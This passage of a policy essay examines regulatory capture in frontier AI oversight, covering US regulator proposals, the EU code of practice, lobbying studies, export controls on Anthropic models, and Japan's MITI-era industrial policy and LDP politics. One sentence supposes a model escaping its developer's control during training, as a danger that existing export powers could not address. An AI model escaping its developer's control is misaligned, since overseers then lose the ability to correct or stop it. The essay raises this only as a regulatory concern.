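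Hassabis compared this body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to FINRA and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules, so an industry can fund its regulator without being in charge of it.

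But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while the United States has only about five frontier AI developers. If those five split the cost equally, each would supply a fifth of the regulator's budget, and the regulator could hardly ignore a company's threat to withhold its share. The fees would have to be compulsory and set by someone other than the companies. With those protections, the plan could make up for CAISI's small budget.

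The administration was considering something similar. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would work together on setting safety standards, with more direct influence than they would have under Hassabis's board of independent experts. The proposal was still changing, and it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what tests it would run. It had reached the White House chief of staff before Hassabis's planned trip to Washington to lobby for his own plan, so that trip can't have prompted it, although earlier conversations might have.

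Nadella, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, usually rivals, all praised Hassabis's plan. They had some reason to prefer a predictable regulator. OpenAI had just made significant changes to a model at the government's request, and both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the government's demands excessive. Sacks disliked the direction of the whole debate, complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models, and letting China catch up.

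Four of the industry's most powerful executives had supported creating a regulator, but by early December the administration was relying on the SI Force and voluntary pledges instead.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act contains little detail on how to meet these requirements, so the EU AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice to supply it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it is obeying the law.

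The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Most were academics or other independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including AI developers, smaller companies, researchers and civil society groups. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

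Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final version requires developers to assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

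Companies had pressed for a lighter code, so this could be a concession to them. The chairs may also have had their own reasons, since discrimination depends heavily on how a customer uses a model and is hard for its developer to measure in advance. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that separate workshops with the chairs gave developers privileged access. Copyright holders thought the final code did too little to protect their work.

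OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later, Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord. Meta could accept voluntary rules that he had written, though they were also much shorter than the code and not backed by law.

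Companies that do not draft a text still have influence over it if it needs their signatures. In December 2026 several leading developers signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "responsible development" of AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, had drafted them after a meeting convened by King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A drafter who wants every major developer to sign has to use wording that the most reluctant one will accept. The EU was in a better position because the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code.

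### Studies of industry influence

Of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 study, 15 mentioned companies' power to set the agenda as a concern, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews help identify ways capture could happen, but they cannot show how often it does, and they took place before most of the current American proposals existed.

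The AI Accountability Lab's count of 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles has a different weakness, because it includes conduct that may not have influenced the rules. The lab found that the most common instances were arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation" and cases in which companies broke or stretched laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. Such arguments may persuade nobody, and a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily influenced its drafting. The total also depends on what journalists chose to cover, and several articles may describe the same campaign.

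For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments that ten American federal agencies received on 40 requests for information and proposed rules about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and files their software could not read, which left 2,664. They then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared the results across kinds of organisation.

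Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, about four in a comment of typical length. This suggests they were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. The figures below show how many sources other groups cited for each source a business cited, in comments of equal length.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
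| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own research, but when they did, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

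These results are evidence against the idea that companies win by citing more research in public comments. They are weaker evidence against information capture as Wagner describes it, in which a regulator struggles with the volume of material. The comparison held comment length constant, so it did not measure whether businesses sent more pages in total. The researchers also left out reports attached to the comments, and these could be a large part of the burden. They could not observe private meetings either, where a company might share technical information it would never publish.

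### Attempts and results

None of these studies shows that lobbying changed policy. A count of successful requests doesn't show which changes officials had already planned or how much each one mattered. Suppose a company asks for 50 changes to a draft rule and officials make 20 of them. If they had already planned 19 of those, the company influenced at most one. But if that one removed the requirement for outside testing, it might matter more than the other 49 requests combined.

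Official responses can mislead too. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues this was partly to protect themselves in court. Comments can still matter, since other research on federal rules has found that businesses have disproportionate influence.

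Counting attempts can also understate influence, because a company may not need to ask for anything if its officials and regulators already think alike. It may also make no further requests after writing the first draft, since the text already contains what it wants.

### When companies are the authors

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that capture is unnecessary because big business has "custody, as the father of the regulations". Stigler makes a similar claim, that industries usually acquire their regulation. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture doesn't require a regulator that was once independent, although the word suggests one and the White House accord never had an independent stage. An industry that steers a rule away from the public interest while writing it has therefore captured the rule, as has one that weakens it later.

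Authorship alone also proves less than Carney suggests. It shows that a company had an opportunity to serve itself, but not that it did so or that the public would otherwise have had a better rule. His description fits the accord, a single page of promises, reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the EU code. Neither Anthropic's bill nor Hassabis's plan had become law by December.

Carney's point is more useful as a warning about remedies, because limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government would not affect a standard that a company wrote before the regulator was involved.

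In Japan, a ministry convened each advisory council, chose its members and usually supplied the staff who drafted its reports, so MITI's officials could make companies argue for every deletion. For the White House accord, however, an executive wrote the draft and gathered support among other executives, and the government joined in. Officials who start with a company's text have to argue for anything they want to add.

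That advantage mattered only if the ministry wanted strict rules and knew enough to write them. The danger in AI is less like the councils than like NISA's reliance on a tsunami assessment method that the power companies had helped to choose. Even if the US government set up an independent regulator with legal powers, the only available tests might be ones the developers had designed.

### The case for letting companies help

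Companies often know about dangers that nobody else has seen. Hashim thought the provisions on containment failures and automated AI research in Anthropic's draft were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, and a company that builds AI systems is well placed to write such provisions. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A regulator that refused to hear from developers would probably write worse rules, some of which might be impossible to follow.

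Developers also compete, so they have reason to expose one another's self-serving proposals. They disagreed about the EU code, and two of the largest technology companies stayed out of the White House accord. Amodei had called for developers to slow down, while Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. An industry this divided is harder to organise than one represented by a single federation, as Keidanren represented much of Japanese business.

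Some companies have asked for binding rules. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models, and even Anthropic's much-criticised draft would have made outside evaluation compulsory. These requests are hard to explain if companies only want weak regulation. They fit better with Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation that benefits them, but a rule that keeps out smaller competitors may also make the public safer.

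The disagreements are less reassuring when all the developers want the same thing. Hassabis's plan pleased executives who agree on little else, and no frontier developer gains from audits that are expensive and likely to delay its products. Competing companies will not expose a weakness that benefits them all. To find such weaknesses, a regulator needs people who know enough to argue with the industry but have no stake in it.

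### How to tell advice from capture

The most useful evidence would be each successive draft and the companies' comments on it. Researchers could then see whether a requirement disappeared after a developer objected and whether anyone else had asked for the change. They can do part of this with the EU's published drafts, but not with the US framework that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic edited in July, because the administration kept its contents secret.

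The reasons for a change also matter. If a developer says that a test is unworkable, officials can ask for its data and have an independent laboratory try the test. If the laboratory confirms the claim, the developer's advice is useful even if it also saves the company money. Suspicion is more reasonable if officials accept the claim without checking it, or drop the test even though independent experts have shown that it works. It is more reasonable still if this happens repeatedly and always in the companies' favour.

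Advice is easier to trust when it goes against the adviser's interests. For example, a developer might recommend a test that its own latest model fails. The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards. If every company's existing models and procedures already meet its own standards, the standards may only describe existing practice. If some fail and the company delays a release to fix them, the accord will have changed what companies do, even though a company wrote it.

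## Does capture depend on the state promoting the industry?

Japanese companies put up with close supervision partly because the ministries that regulated them also controlled things they needed in order to grow. Frontier AI developers don't need a ministry to find them money or customers, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that their regulators will be captured as Japan's were. But this reason holds only if the ties between Japanese companies and ministries depended on the state promoting industry. The most powerful tools of promotion had mostly gone by about 1970, well before the failures of bank and nuclear supervision.

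### What the ministries controlled

The most powerful tool was control of foreign currency. From 1949 the law concentrated the country's foreign currency with the government and authorised banks, and the government regularly budgeted it for imports. Companies could import some goods freely until the money for them ran out. For the rest, MITI decided how much currency each company could have. According to *The Foreign Exchange Allocation Policy in Postwar Japan* (Okazaki and Korenaga, 1999), the currency allocated this way came to $931 million of a total of $1.1 billion in the first half of 1954, but only $705 million of $3.8 billion in the second half of 1963.

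An allotment was valuable because the official exchange rate made dollars cheap. A company that received $1 million paid 360 million yen for it, while the same dollars cost more than 400 million yen on the black market. The limits also kept imports scarce, so the company could sell whatever it imported at a high price in Japan.

Companies also needed permission to buy foreign technology under most long-term contracts. *Foreign Technology Acquisition Policy and Firm Performance in Japan, 1957-1970* (Kiyota and Okazaki 2005) describes how an application passed from the Bank of Japan to several sections of MITI and then to a council that also heard from the Ministry of Finance. If officials disliked an application, they advised the company to withdraw it, and they formally refused it only if the company would not. Until 1961 officials approved only technology that would benefit Japan, but after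 that they approved any technology unless they saw some harm in it. Listed companies acquired 136 technologies in 1962 and 291 in 1963, which suggests that the old rule had held back many acquisitions.

The government supplied credit through the Japan Development Bank, founded in 1951. In the 1950s it made more long-term loans than all the private banks together, according to *Development state evolving* (Okazaki, 2017). From 1952, companies in chosen industries could also write off half the cost of new equipment in the year they installed it. This only postponed their taxes, but with interest rates around 10% a year, the delay was valuable.

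The government also helped companies by protecting them from competitors. In 1954, MITI sharply cut the foreign currency available for importing passenger cars, and the government limited car imports until October 1965, by which time Japanese carmakers were exporting. The Diet also exempted many cartels from the Antimonopoly Act. The APEC Competition Policy and Law Database's *Japanese Deregulation Efforts* counts 1,079 exempt cartels in March 1966 and as few as 10 in April 1997.

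### Who depended on whom

These tools gave companies good reason to stay on friendly terms with MITI but did not make them obedient. In 1961 MITI proposed to consolidate the carmakers into three groups, but the companies resisted, and Japan still had ten carmakers in 1991 (Okuno-Fujiwara, 1991, *Industrial Policy in Japan*). MITI also wanted a law that would let it steer mergers in industries such as cars, special steel and petrochemicals. The bill reached the Diet in 1963 but never passed, because the Ministry of Finance, the banks and the Socialist Party would not support it.

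MITI could refuse companies too. In 1956 the large cotton spinners wanted fewer imports of raw cotton, to support the price of their products, and MITI gave them what they wanted in its next currency budget. They asked again for the following half-year, but MITI increased the cotton budget because their profit margins were already high. MITI also published its criteria for dividing currency among companies, in many cases their exports and production capacity (Okazaki and Korenaga 1997, an earlier version of their paper), and this left less room for favours.

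The ministries depended on the companies in a different way, because a ministry had failed if its industry declined. Okuno-Fujiwara explains that each ministry was responsible for the "sound development" of its industries, so it tended to take those industries' side inside the government.

Coal mining is a good example. In 1955 MITI obtained a law that banned most new oil-fired boilers, so that factories would keep burning coal. Oil became much cheaper than coal in 1958, and energy-intensive industries objected to the ban. The government relaxed it in 1960, but MITI kept its target of 55 million tons of coal a year until 1966. MITI may have persisted for reasons other than pressure from the mining companies, since the mines had employed about 322,000 people in 1953 and domestic coal saved foreign currency. Either way, MITI had spent years building up the industry and found it hard to let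 it shrink.

### Did support go to the strongest industries?

Beason and Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; journal version 1996) found that a disproportionate share of MITI's support went to slow-growing sectors, and found no evidence that it raised productivity. If MITI had chosen industries for their prospects, its support should have gone mainly to those that grew fastest.

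Beason and Weinstein compared the help each sector received with the average for all sectors, because a loan on easy terms gives a sector no advantage if every other sector has one. Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, adds that in their results the help went heavily to politically influential sectors. He repeated the analysis for the 1990s and found no reliable link between support and growth. Mining, which was shrinking, received by far the largest tax breaks. Beason has since written in *The Hill* that industrial policy was not responsible for Japan's postwar success.

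A strong reply came from Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *New Economics of Industrial Policy*. They argue that a sensible government would also give most help to industries that grow slowly. Their model describes an industry's growth as

growth = A × (1 − θ(1 − s)) − c(s).

A is the growth the industry could achieve if nothing held it back. θ, between 0 and 1, measures how badly the market fails the industry, for example because companies cannot keep the benefits of their own research. The subsidy s, also between 0 and 1, makes up for part of that failure, and c(s) is the cost of the subsidy.

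Suppose that A is 10% a year and c(s) is 5s². The best subsidy then equals θ. An industry with a small problem, where θ is 0.2, should receive a subsidy of 0.2 and will grow by 8.2% a year instead of 8%. An industry with a large problem, where θ is 0.6, should receive 0.6 and will grow by 5.8% instead of 4%. The subsidy helps the second industry far more, but a researcher comparing the two would see that the one with more support grew more slowly.

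A government that handed out subsidies to its friends would produce the same pattern, so Beason and Weinstein's result can't show whether politics or good judgement guided MITI. The reply doesn't show that MITI judged well, either. The coal policy is hard to defend as a cure for a market failure, since oil was cheaper.

Kiyota and Okazaki's study of technology licences avoids some of this difficulty because it compares companies instead of whole sectors. It covers more than 1,100 listed companies and about 1,700 licences between 1957 and 1970. Until the rules were relaxed, inefficient companies that had already held licences tended to get more of them. This may have been favouritism towards insiders, though companies would also have found the procedure easier after going through it once. Even so, the companies that acquired technology invested more and their output per worker grew much faster,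 so the policy may have been useful to the country even if it favoured insiders.

In Japan, coal mines and inefficient manufacturers needed the ministries more than the strongest exporters did. Similarly, weak banks were the most likely to take on retired officials from the Ministry of Finance. Frontier AI developers are growing fast and investors are eager to fund them. At present they therefore resemble the Japanese companies that could most easily ignore MITI, though a fall in investment could quickly change that.

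### Ties that outlasted the tools

The government abolished the currency budget in 1964 and made most technology licences nearly automatic in 1968. If companies had kept up ties with officials only to obtain currency and licences, those ties should have loosened in the 1970s. But former officials became more common on the boards of Japan's largest firms during the 1980s. NISA, the nuclear regulator, was founded 37 years after the currency budget ended.

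Promotion continued in a gentler form. Between 1976 and 1979 MITI paid 29 billion yen of the cost of a joint project, about 70 billion yen in total, in which five computer makers developed methods for producing better chips. The project led to more than 1,000 patent applications. Okuno-Fujiwara considered it a success, but he could not find out why those five companies took part and a sixth major computer maker, Oki Electric, did not. He saw the project as another policy that favoured an industry's insiders.

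State promotion of industry distinguishes Japan's case from that of frontier AI, but less than it first appears to. Private investors pay for most of the AI industry's growth, but private companies also paid for most of Japan's research in the years when its supervision of banks was failing. In 1987 the Japanese government funded only 19.9% of the country's research and development, while the American government funded 48.2% of American research and development, much of it for defence.

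The change in tools may even have weakened supervision. In the 1950s MITI could threaten to withhold something a company badly needed. In the 2000s METI still wanted nuclear power to succeed, but NISA could only ask TEPCO to strengthen its old reactors. A department responsible for an industry's success is badly placed to regulate it if it has little to threaten it with. CAISI, which promotes American AI and has no power over developers, fits that description better than MITI did in 1955.

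### Public and private money in American AI

Developers have raised far more money than they have received in direct government support. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, but the money was to be private. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon pay for their own data centres, mostly from profits and borrowing.

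The main kinds of federal support that began in 2025 went largely to other parts of the industry:

| Support | Main recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts, July 2025 | AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each |
| Government shareholding, August 2025 | A chip maker, Intel | $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company |
| Faster permits and federal land, July 2025 | Builders of data centres | No fixed sum; open to projects of at least $500 million, among others |
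| Export programme, July 2025 | Groups of chip, cloud and AI companies | No fixed sum; federal loans and guarantees |

OpenAI's defence contract was worth at most 0.5% of the amount it was raising from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 in the summer of 2025, so neither seems to have seen the government mainly as a source of income. They may have wanted its goodwill, or hoped that officials who got used to their products would pay full price later.

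Chip makers' relationship with the state looks more like the one Japanese companies had with MITI. Most of the money for the government's Intel shares came from grants it had already promised the company. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. As in Japan in 1955, officials were deciding company by company who could trade and on what terms.

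AI developers benefit indirectly from government help to chip makers and data centres. The groups also overlap. Google, for example, trains frontier models, runs a cloud business and designs its own chips. But an AI developer that lost the government's favour would still have its investors and most of its customers, while a Japanese manufacturer that lost its foreign currency allotment in 1955 might have had no raw materials.

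Some developers would like more support. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. In November its finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. Trump's adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. But the politics may be shifting in the industry's favour. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complains that both American parties now like industrial policy, including government stakes in private companies. If developers came to rely on public guarantees, officials would have a financial reason to keep those developers' models on the market.

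### The export controls on Fable

The government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 is evidence that officials do not always protect a favoured industry. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all its customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

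The controls lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department ended them on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then brought Fable back with additional cybersecurity safeguards after discussions with the government that it called "productive", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

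The department had taken two of the country's most advanced AI products off the market while it was trying to help American companies sell AI abroad. Promoting the industry evidently did not prevent the department from acting, and Anthropic changed its product as a result. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, so it may have been an easier target than a company on better terms with the White House.

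The legal basis also limits what we can conclude from the case. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, explains that the department relied on a law about technologies essential to national security and on a rule that lets it notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular exports. These powers suit dangers from foreign users, but they would be much harder to use against a danger that arose inside an American company, such as a model that escaped its developer's control during training.

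The episode resembles MITI's conduct in the 1950s more than NISA's. Officials used a broad licensing power to restrict one company by letter, then lifted the restriction after private talks. MITI sometimes used such powers against companies it was trying to help, including the cotton spinners. A government with this kind of power can be strict, but the public has no assurance that it will be strict about the right things.

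### METI and Japan's own AI developers

Japan's AI policy is the closest surviving match for the old relationship, because METI is again paying a group of large Japanese companies to catch up with foreign rivals. Since February 2024, METI has provided Japanese developers with computing power through its GENIAC programme. In June 2026 it announced a much larger project, in which the company Noetra will develop a model to control robots. METI will provide 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) and wants to make the model widely available to Japanese companies, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. The total could reach 1 trillion yen over five years (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*).

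Noetra's main shareholders are SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda. The government's first payment to Noetra alone is about 13 times what MITI gave the 1970s chip project, not adjusted for inflation. Noetra may be less exclusive than that project, since it expects eventually to have 44 investors (李, *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来*). The government will check each year whether Noetra has met its targets before releasing more money, according to the same article.

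METI also oversees the Information-technology Promotion Agency, the public body that houses Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024. The institute publishes guides to testing AI systems but cannot stop a company from releasing a system. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, did little to change this. It expects companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance and advice, but it contains no fines. Japan is therefore again relying on something close to administrative guidance to regulate an industry in which METI has invested heavily.

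This arrangement creates the same conflict of interest as NISA's position inside METI, but so far it has had little chance to do harm. Noetra is only beginning to develop its model. It plans to install about 27,500 advanced Nvidia chips in a computing centre that should open in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. The best models that Japanese customers use today are American, and METI has much less reason to protect them.

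Noetra will be a good test of the Japanese half of the comparison. Juhász and colleagues argue that a government can't always pick winners and doesn't need to if it can "let losers go". If Noetra misses its yearly targets and METI keeps paying, METI will be repeating what MITI did with coal. It would be more worrying if METI discouraged the safety institute from publishing a fault it had found in Noetra's model. Given Incerti's findings on METI officials and government loans, it will also be worth watching whether Noetra's shareholders hire retired METI officials. The government's yearly reports will list shareholders that hire them straight from the ministry.

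### Capture without promotion

Regulators have been lenient towards industries that the state was not trying to build up. Japan's law on large shops, for example, let MITI delay or shrink new shops of more than 500 square metres to protect small retailers. A shop that filed the right notices should have been able to open after seven months, but MITI let local shopkeepers hold an extra round of talks that the law did not mention and that had no time limit. One supermarket company waited eight and a half years. In 1979 MITI instructed that shops must open within 13 months of the first notice, so the shopkeepers held their talks before the notice.

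Small shops' numbers and organisation were enough for capture, although they were not a strategic industry and did not need MITI's currency or technology licences. The large chains did not object publicly until the American government did. Okuno-Fujiwara explains why with an example. Suppose a town offers a profit of $5 million to one large shop or $1 million each to three. If negotiating entry costs a newcomer $3 million, the first shop to arrive still makes $2 million and has no rivals, whereas it would make $1 million in an open market. Customers lost out but had no way to complain.

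A regulator can give way to an industry it has no duty to promote, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it was lenient with the Davis-Besse plant. Promotion also doesn't guarantee an iron triangle. Juhász and colleagues report nearly 18,000 industrial policy measures worldwide between 2010 and 2022, about three quarters of them in the richest fifth of countries, but few of those countries are known for ministries as close to business as Japan's.

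Promotion probably makes capture more likely because it gives officials a reason to want the industry to succeed. Concern for national security can give them a similar reason even without subsidies. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race", and an official who believes that China will overtake the United States may see a month of testing as wasted time. This would be closer to capture if AI companies had spread the fear of China to avoid rules they disliked, but it would not be capture if officials had reached that view on their own.

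National security also gives officials reasons to be strict, as Anthropic found. Officials will therefore probably act quickly when a model could help a foreign government or a hacker, and more slowly when the danger comes from how fast American companies are working. NISA had no comparable reason to be strict with TEPCO, because a weak seawall did not help a foreign rival.

A government's dependence on an industry's investment can have the same effect as a duty to promote the industry. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials in market economies look after business without being asked, because they need companies to invest and hire. The leniency of American state bank supervisors, who worried about the local economy, offers some support for his argument. AI investment has become large enough for a national government to have the same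 worry, even if it never lends money to AI developers.

The ban on Fable did not seriously test that worry, because it affected one company for less than three weeks and customers could switch to a rival's model. An order that stopped every frontier developer at once would threaten far more investment, and the US government has not yet had to decide whether to issue one.

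## Does capture depend on one party staying in power?

State promotion and the LDP's expectation of winning every election may both have sustained Japan's iron triangle. AI developers in the United States cannot rely on one party staying in power, because the presidency and Congress regularly change hands. How far this turnover protects AI oversight from capture depends on how much the LDP's security in office mattered to Japanese companies and officials.

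### Why a party that always wins is a better partner

Many favours in Japan were returned only years later. Companies donated long before they needed help with a particular bill, and officials built relationships with legislators long before they retired. The LDP could credibly promise to return these favours because it expected to still be in office. A party that may lose the next election can't promise this as credibly. Similarly, an official has less reason to trust a firm's promise of a future job if their dealings may soon end.

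Suppose a company can donate $1 million to a party now in return for a favour worth $1.5 million in ten years. If the party has a 95% chance of still being in office, the favour is worth about $1.4 million on average (ignoring interest), and the donation makes sense. If two parties alternate and each has a 50% chance, the favour is worth only $750,000 and the donation isn't worth making. But a favour worth $3 million would still justify the donation. The company could even guarantee that favour by giving $1 million to each party, and still come out $1 million ahead. Changes of government should therefore prevent the less valuable bargains but not the most valuable ones.

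Changes of government also let new ministers read their predecessors' files, so officials who have done a company a favour are more likely to be exposed. Companies find it harder to maintain ties with a ministry if many officials leave with their minister. A new American president fills about 4,000 posts, whereas almost everyone in a Japanese ministry is a career official. The ties between a Japanese ministry and its industry might therefore survive a change of government that would break similar ties in Washington.

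### The coalition of 1993 and its aftermath

The LDP first lost power in August 1993, to a coalition of its rivals under Morihiro Hosokawa. Jiro Saito, the top official at the Ministry of Finance, then worked with the coalition's chief strategist on a plan to replace the 3% consumption tax with a 7% "national welfare tax". Hosokawa announced it in February 1994 and dropped it within days. The ministry had pursued its own aim through whichever politicians were in office, but Saito had made enemies in the LDP, which was back in government by the summer.

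The coalition lasted less than a year, too short a time to change how ministries supervised companies. Its main legacy was the 1994 electoral reform, which introduced single-seat districts for the lower house. Yamaguchi (2011), in *Policy Formation under the Democratic Party of Japan*, traces the 2009 change of government to this reform, which forced the LDP's opponents to unite to win seats.

The LDP also needed coalition partners when it returned to power, and a minister from one of them exposed a failure at the health ministry. In 1996 Naoto Kan, a health minister from a small party in the coalition, made his officials search for old files on blood products. The files showed that officials had discussed the danger of HIV in the products in 1983, years before patients stopped receiving them. Well over a thousand people with haemophilia had contracted the virus. A former head of the ministry's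 pharmaceutical bureau had run one of the companies that sold the products. The disclosure came far too late for the patients, but it is good evidence that weaker one-party rule can bring lenient regulation to light.

### What the Democratic Party of Japan changed

The DPJ took office in September 2009 and tried to move decisions from party committees and officials to ministers. It gave junior ministers more of the work and closed its own policy committees, so lobbyists had no equivalent of the LDP's committees to approach. It also stopped officials from answering questions for ministers in the Diet and restricted their contact with the press. BCCJ Acumen's *End of ‘Iron Triangle?’* (2009), published by the British Chamber of Commerce in Japan, judged the tie between business and politicians the most damaged of the triangle's three. Few companies had built relationships with the opposition,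 because they saw little chance of the LDP losing.

This is what we would expect if companies had backed the LDP because it was sure to govern. But the magazine thought the tie between business and officials had suffered least, since officials still saw the interests of big corporations as largely the same as the country's. A new government can replace the politicians companies know without changing what officials believe.

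The change of government made some hidden information public, which Yamaguchi (2010) counts among the DPJ's achievements in *The Failings and Potential of the DPJ Administration*. But the DPJ's policies soon moved closer to the LDP's. The party lost its majority in the upper house in July 2010, and Kan, by then prime minister, planned to cut the corporate tax rate by five percentage points. Yamaguchi blames this shift on a lack of clear principles in a party whose members had united mainly to defeat the LDP.

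The tax plan is hard to explain as repayment for donations, since business had mostly funded the LDP. Kan may have thought that Japan needed more investment. If so, a party can adopt policies that business wants without owing it anything, and replacing the party in power will not change this.

*“Iron Triangle” of Policymaking Persists Under DPJ Government* argued in March 2012 that the triangle had survived. It said that the DPJ came to depend on officials after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, because it could not manage the crisis without them, and that companies then gathered round the party. These claims call for some caution. Yoichi Masuzoe, who wrote the column, led a rival party and had been a minister in LDP governments from 2007 to 2009, according to Nippon.com's profile, *Masuzoe Yōichi*. He had an interest in presenting the DPJ as no better than the LDP, and the column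 gives no figures on donations or on how officials treated companies.

Public works spending, which had helped the LDP win support from builders and rural voters, also shrank before the DPJ took office. Yamaguchi reports that it peaked at about 15 trillion yen in 1998 and had fallen to 6.7 trillion by 2008. The LDP was therefore weakening one of the best-known triangles while it was still in power.

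### Postal reform and the tie that held

The LDP also attacked the triangle around the post office. Local postmasters gathered votes for the party, and the government channelled people's postal savings into public corporations, which built projects that politicians wanted and gave jobs to retired officials. *The Changing Nature of the "Iron Triangle" Phenomenon* (Rakhmanko, 2015) examines what happened when reforms cut this flow of money and privatised the postal service.

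LDP prime minister Junichiro Koizumi pushed privatisation through against much of his own party. When the upper house rejected his bills in August 2005, he dissolved the lower house and refused to endorse LDP members who had opposed him. The LDP won 296 of the 480 seats in the election that followed, and the bills passed that October. An earlier reform had already ended the automatic transfer of postal savings to the Ministry of Finance, and the programme's funding for public corporations fell by 62% between 1995 and 2005.

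Rakhmanko concludes that politicians' ties with both the postmasters and the officials weakened, but the tie between the communications ministry and the postal business held. The ministry could still inspect the new companies, which needed its approval for their business plans. Its officials did little to resist privatisation, perhaps because they expected better-paid retirement jobs at a private company than at a public one.

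The evidence that the tie between officials and companies survived is thin. It comes from a master's thesis that draws on interviews with three academics in 2010. The thesis shows that the ministry kept powers that made its officials worth hiring, but it does not count the officials the companies hired or show that the ministry treated the companies leniently. An LDP prime minister also carried out the reform, so the case can't show what a change of governing party would have done. The case does make it more believable that officials and companies could stay close after politicians had withdrawn.

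The political ties also survived. An organised group that loses one party's protection can look for another's, as the postmasters did when they moved their support to the DPJ and a small allied party, which promised to reverse the privatisation. In October 2009 the DPJ government, which had campaigned against *amakudari*, put Jiro Saito in charge of Japan Post. In 2012 the Diet dropped the 2017 deadline for selling the postal bank and insurer, with votes from both the DPJ and the LDP. The Economist's *Japan Post finally faces deep structural reforms* (2018) still described the company as having political clout.

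### The LDP after its funding scandal

The LDP's hold on office has recently looked both weaker and stronger than it did during the Cold War. In late 2023 a scandal broke over LDP factions that had hidden income from fundraising events. The party then lost its majority in both houses. Its coalition partner, Komeito, left the government in October 2025, largely because the LDP would not accept tighter limits on company donations. Four months later, the LDP won a landslide in the lower house.

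Fundraising recovered before the LDP regained its majority. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Parteien nehmen nach dem Schwarzgeldskandal wieder mehr Geld durch Spendenveranstaltungen ein*, reports that income from political fundraising events rose by 37.3% in 2025, after the slush-fund scandal had reduced it in 2024. This was partly a return to normal after a bad year, but ticket buyers evidently came back before it was clear that the LDP would regain its old dominance.

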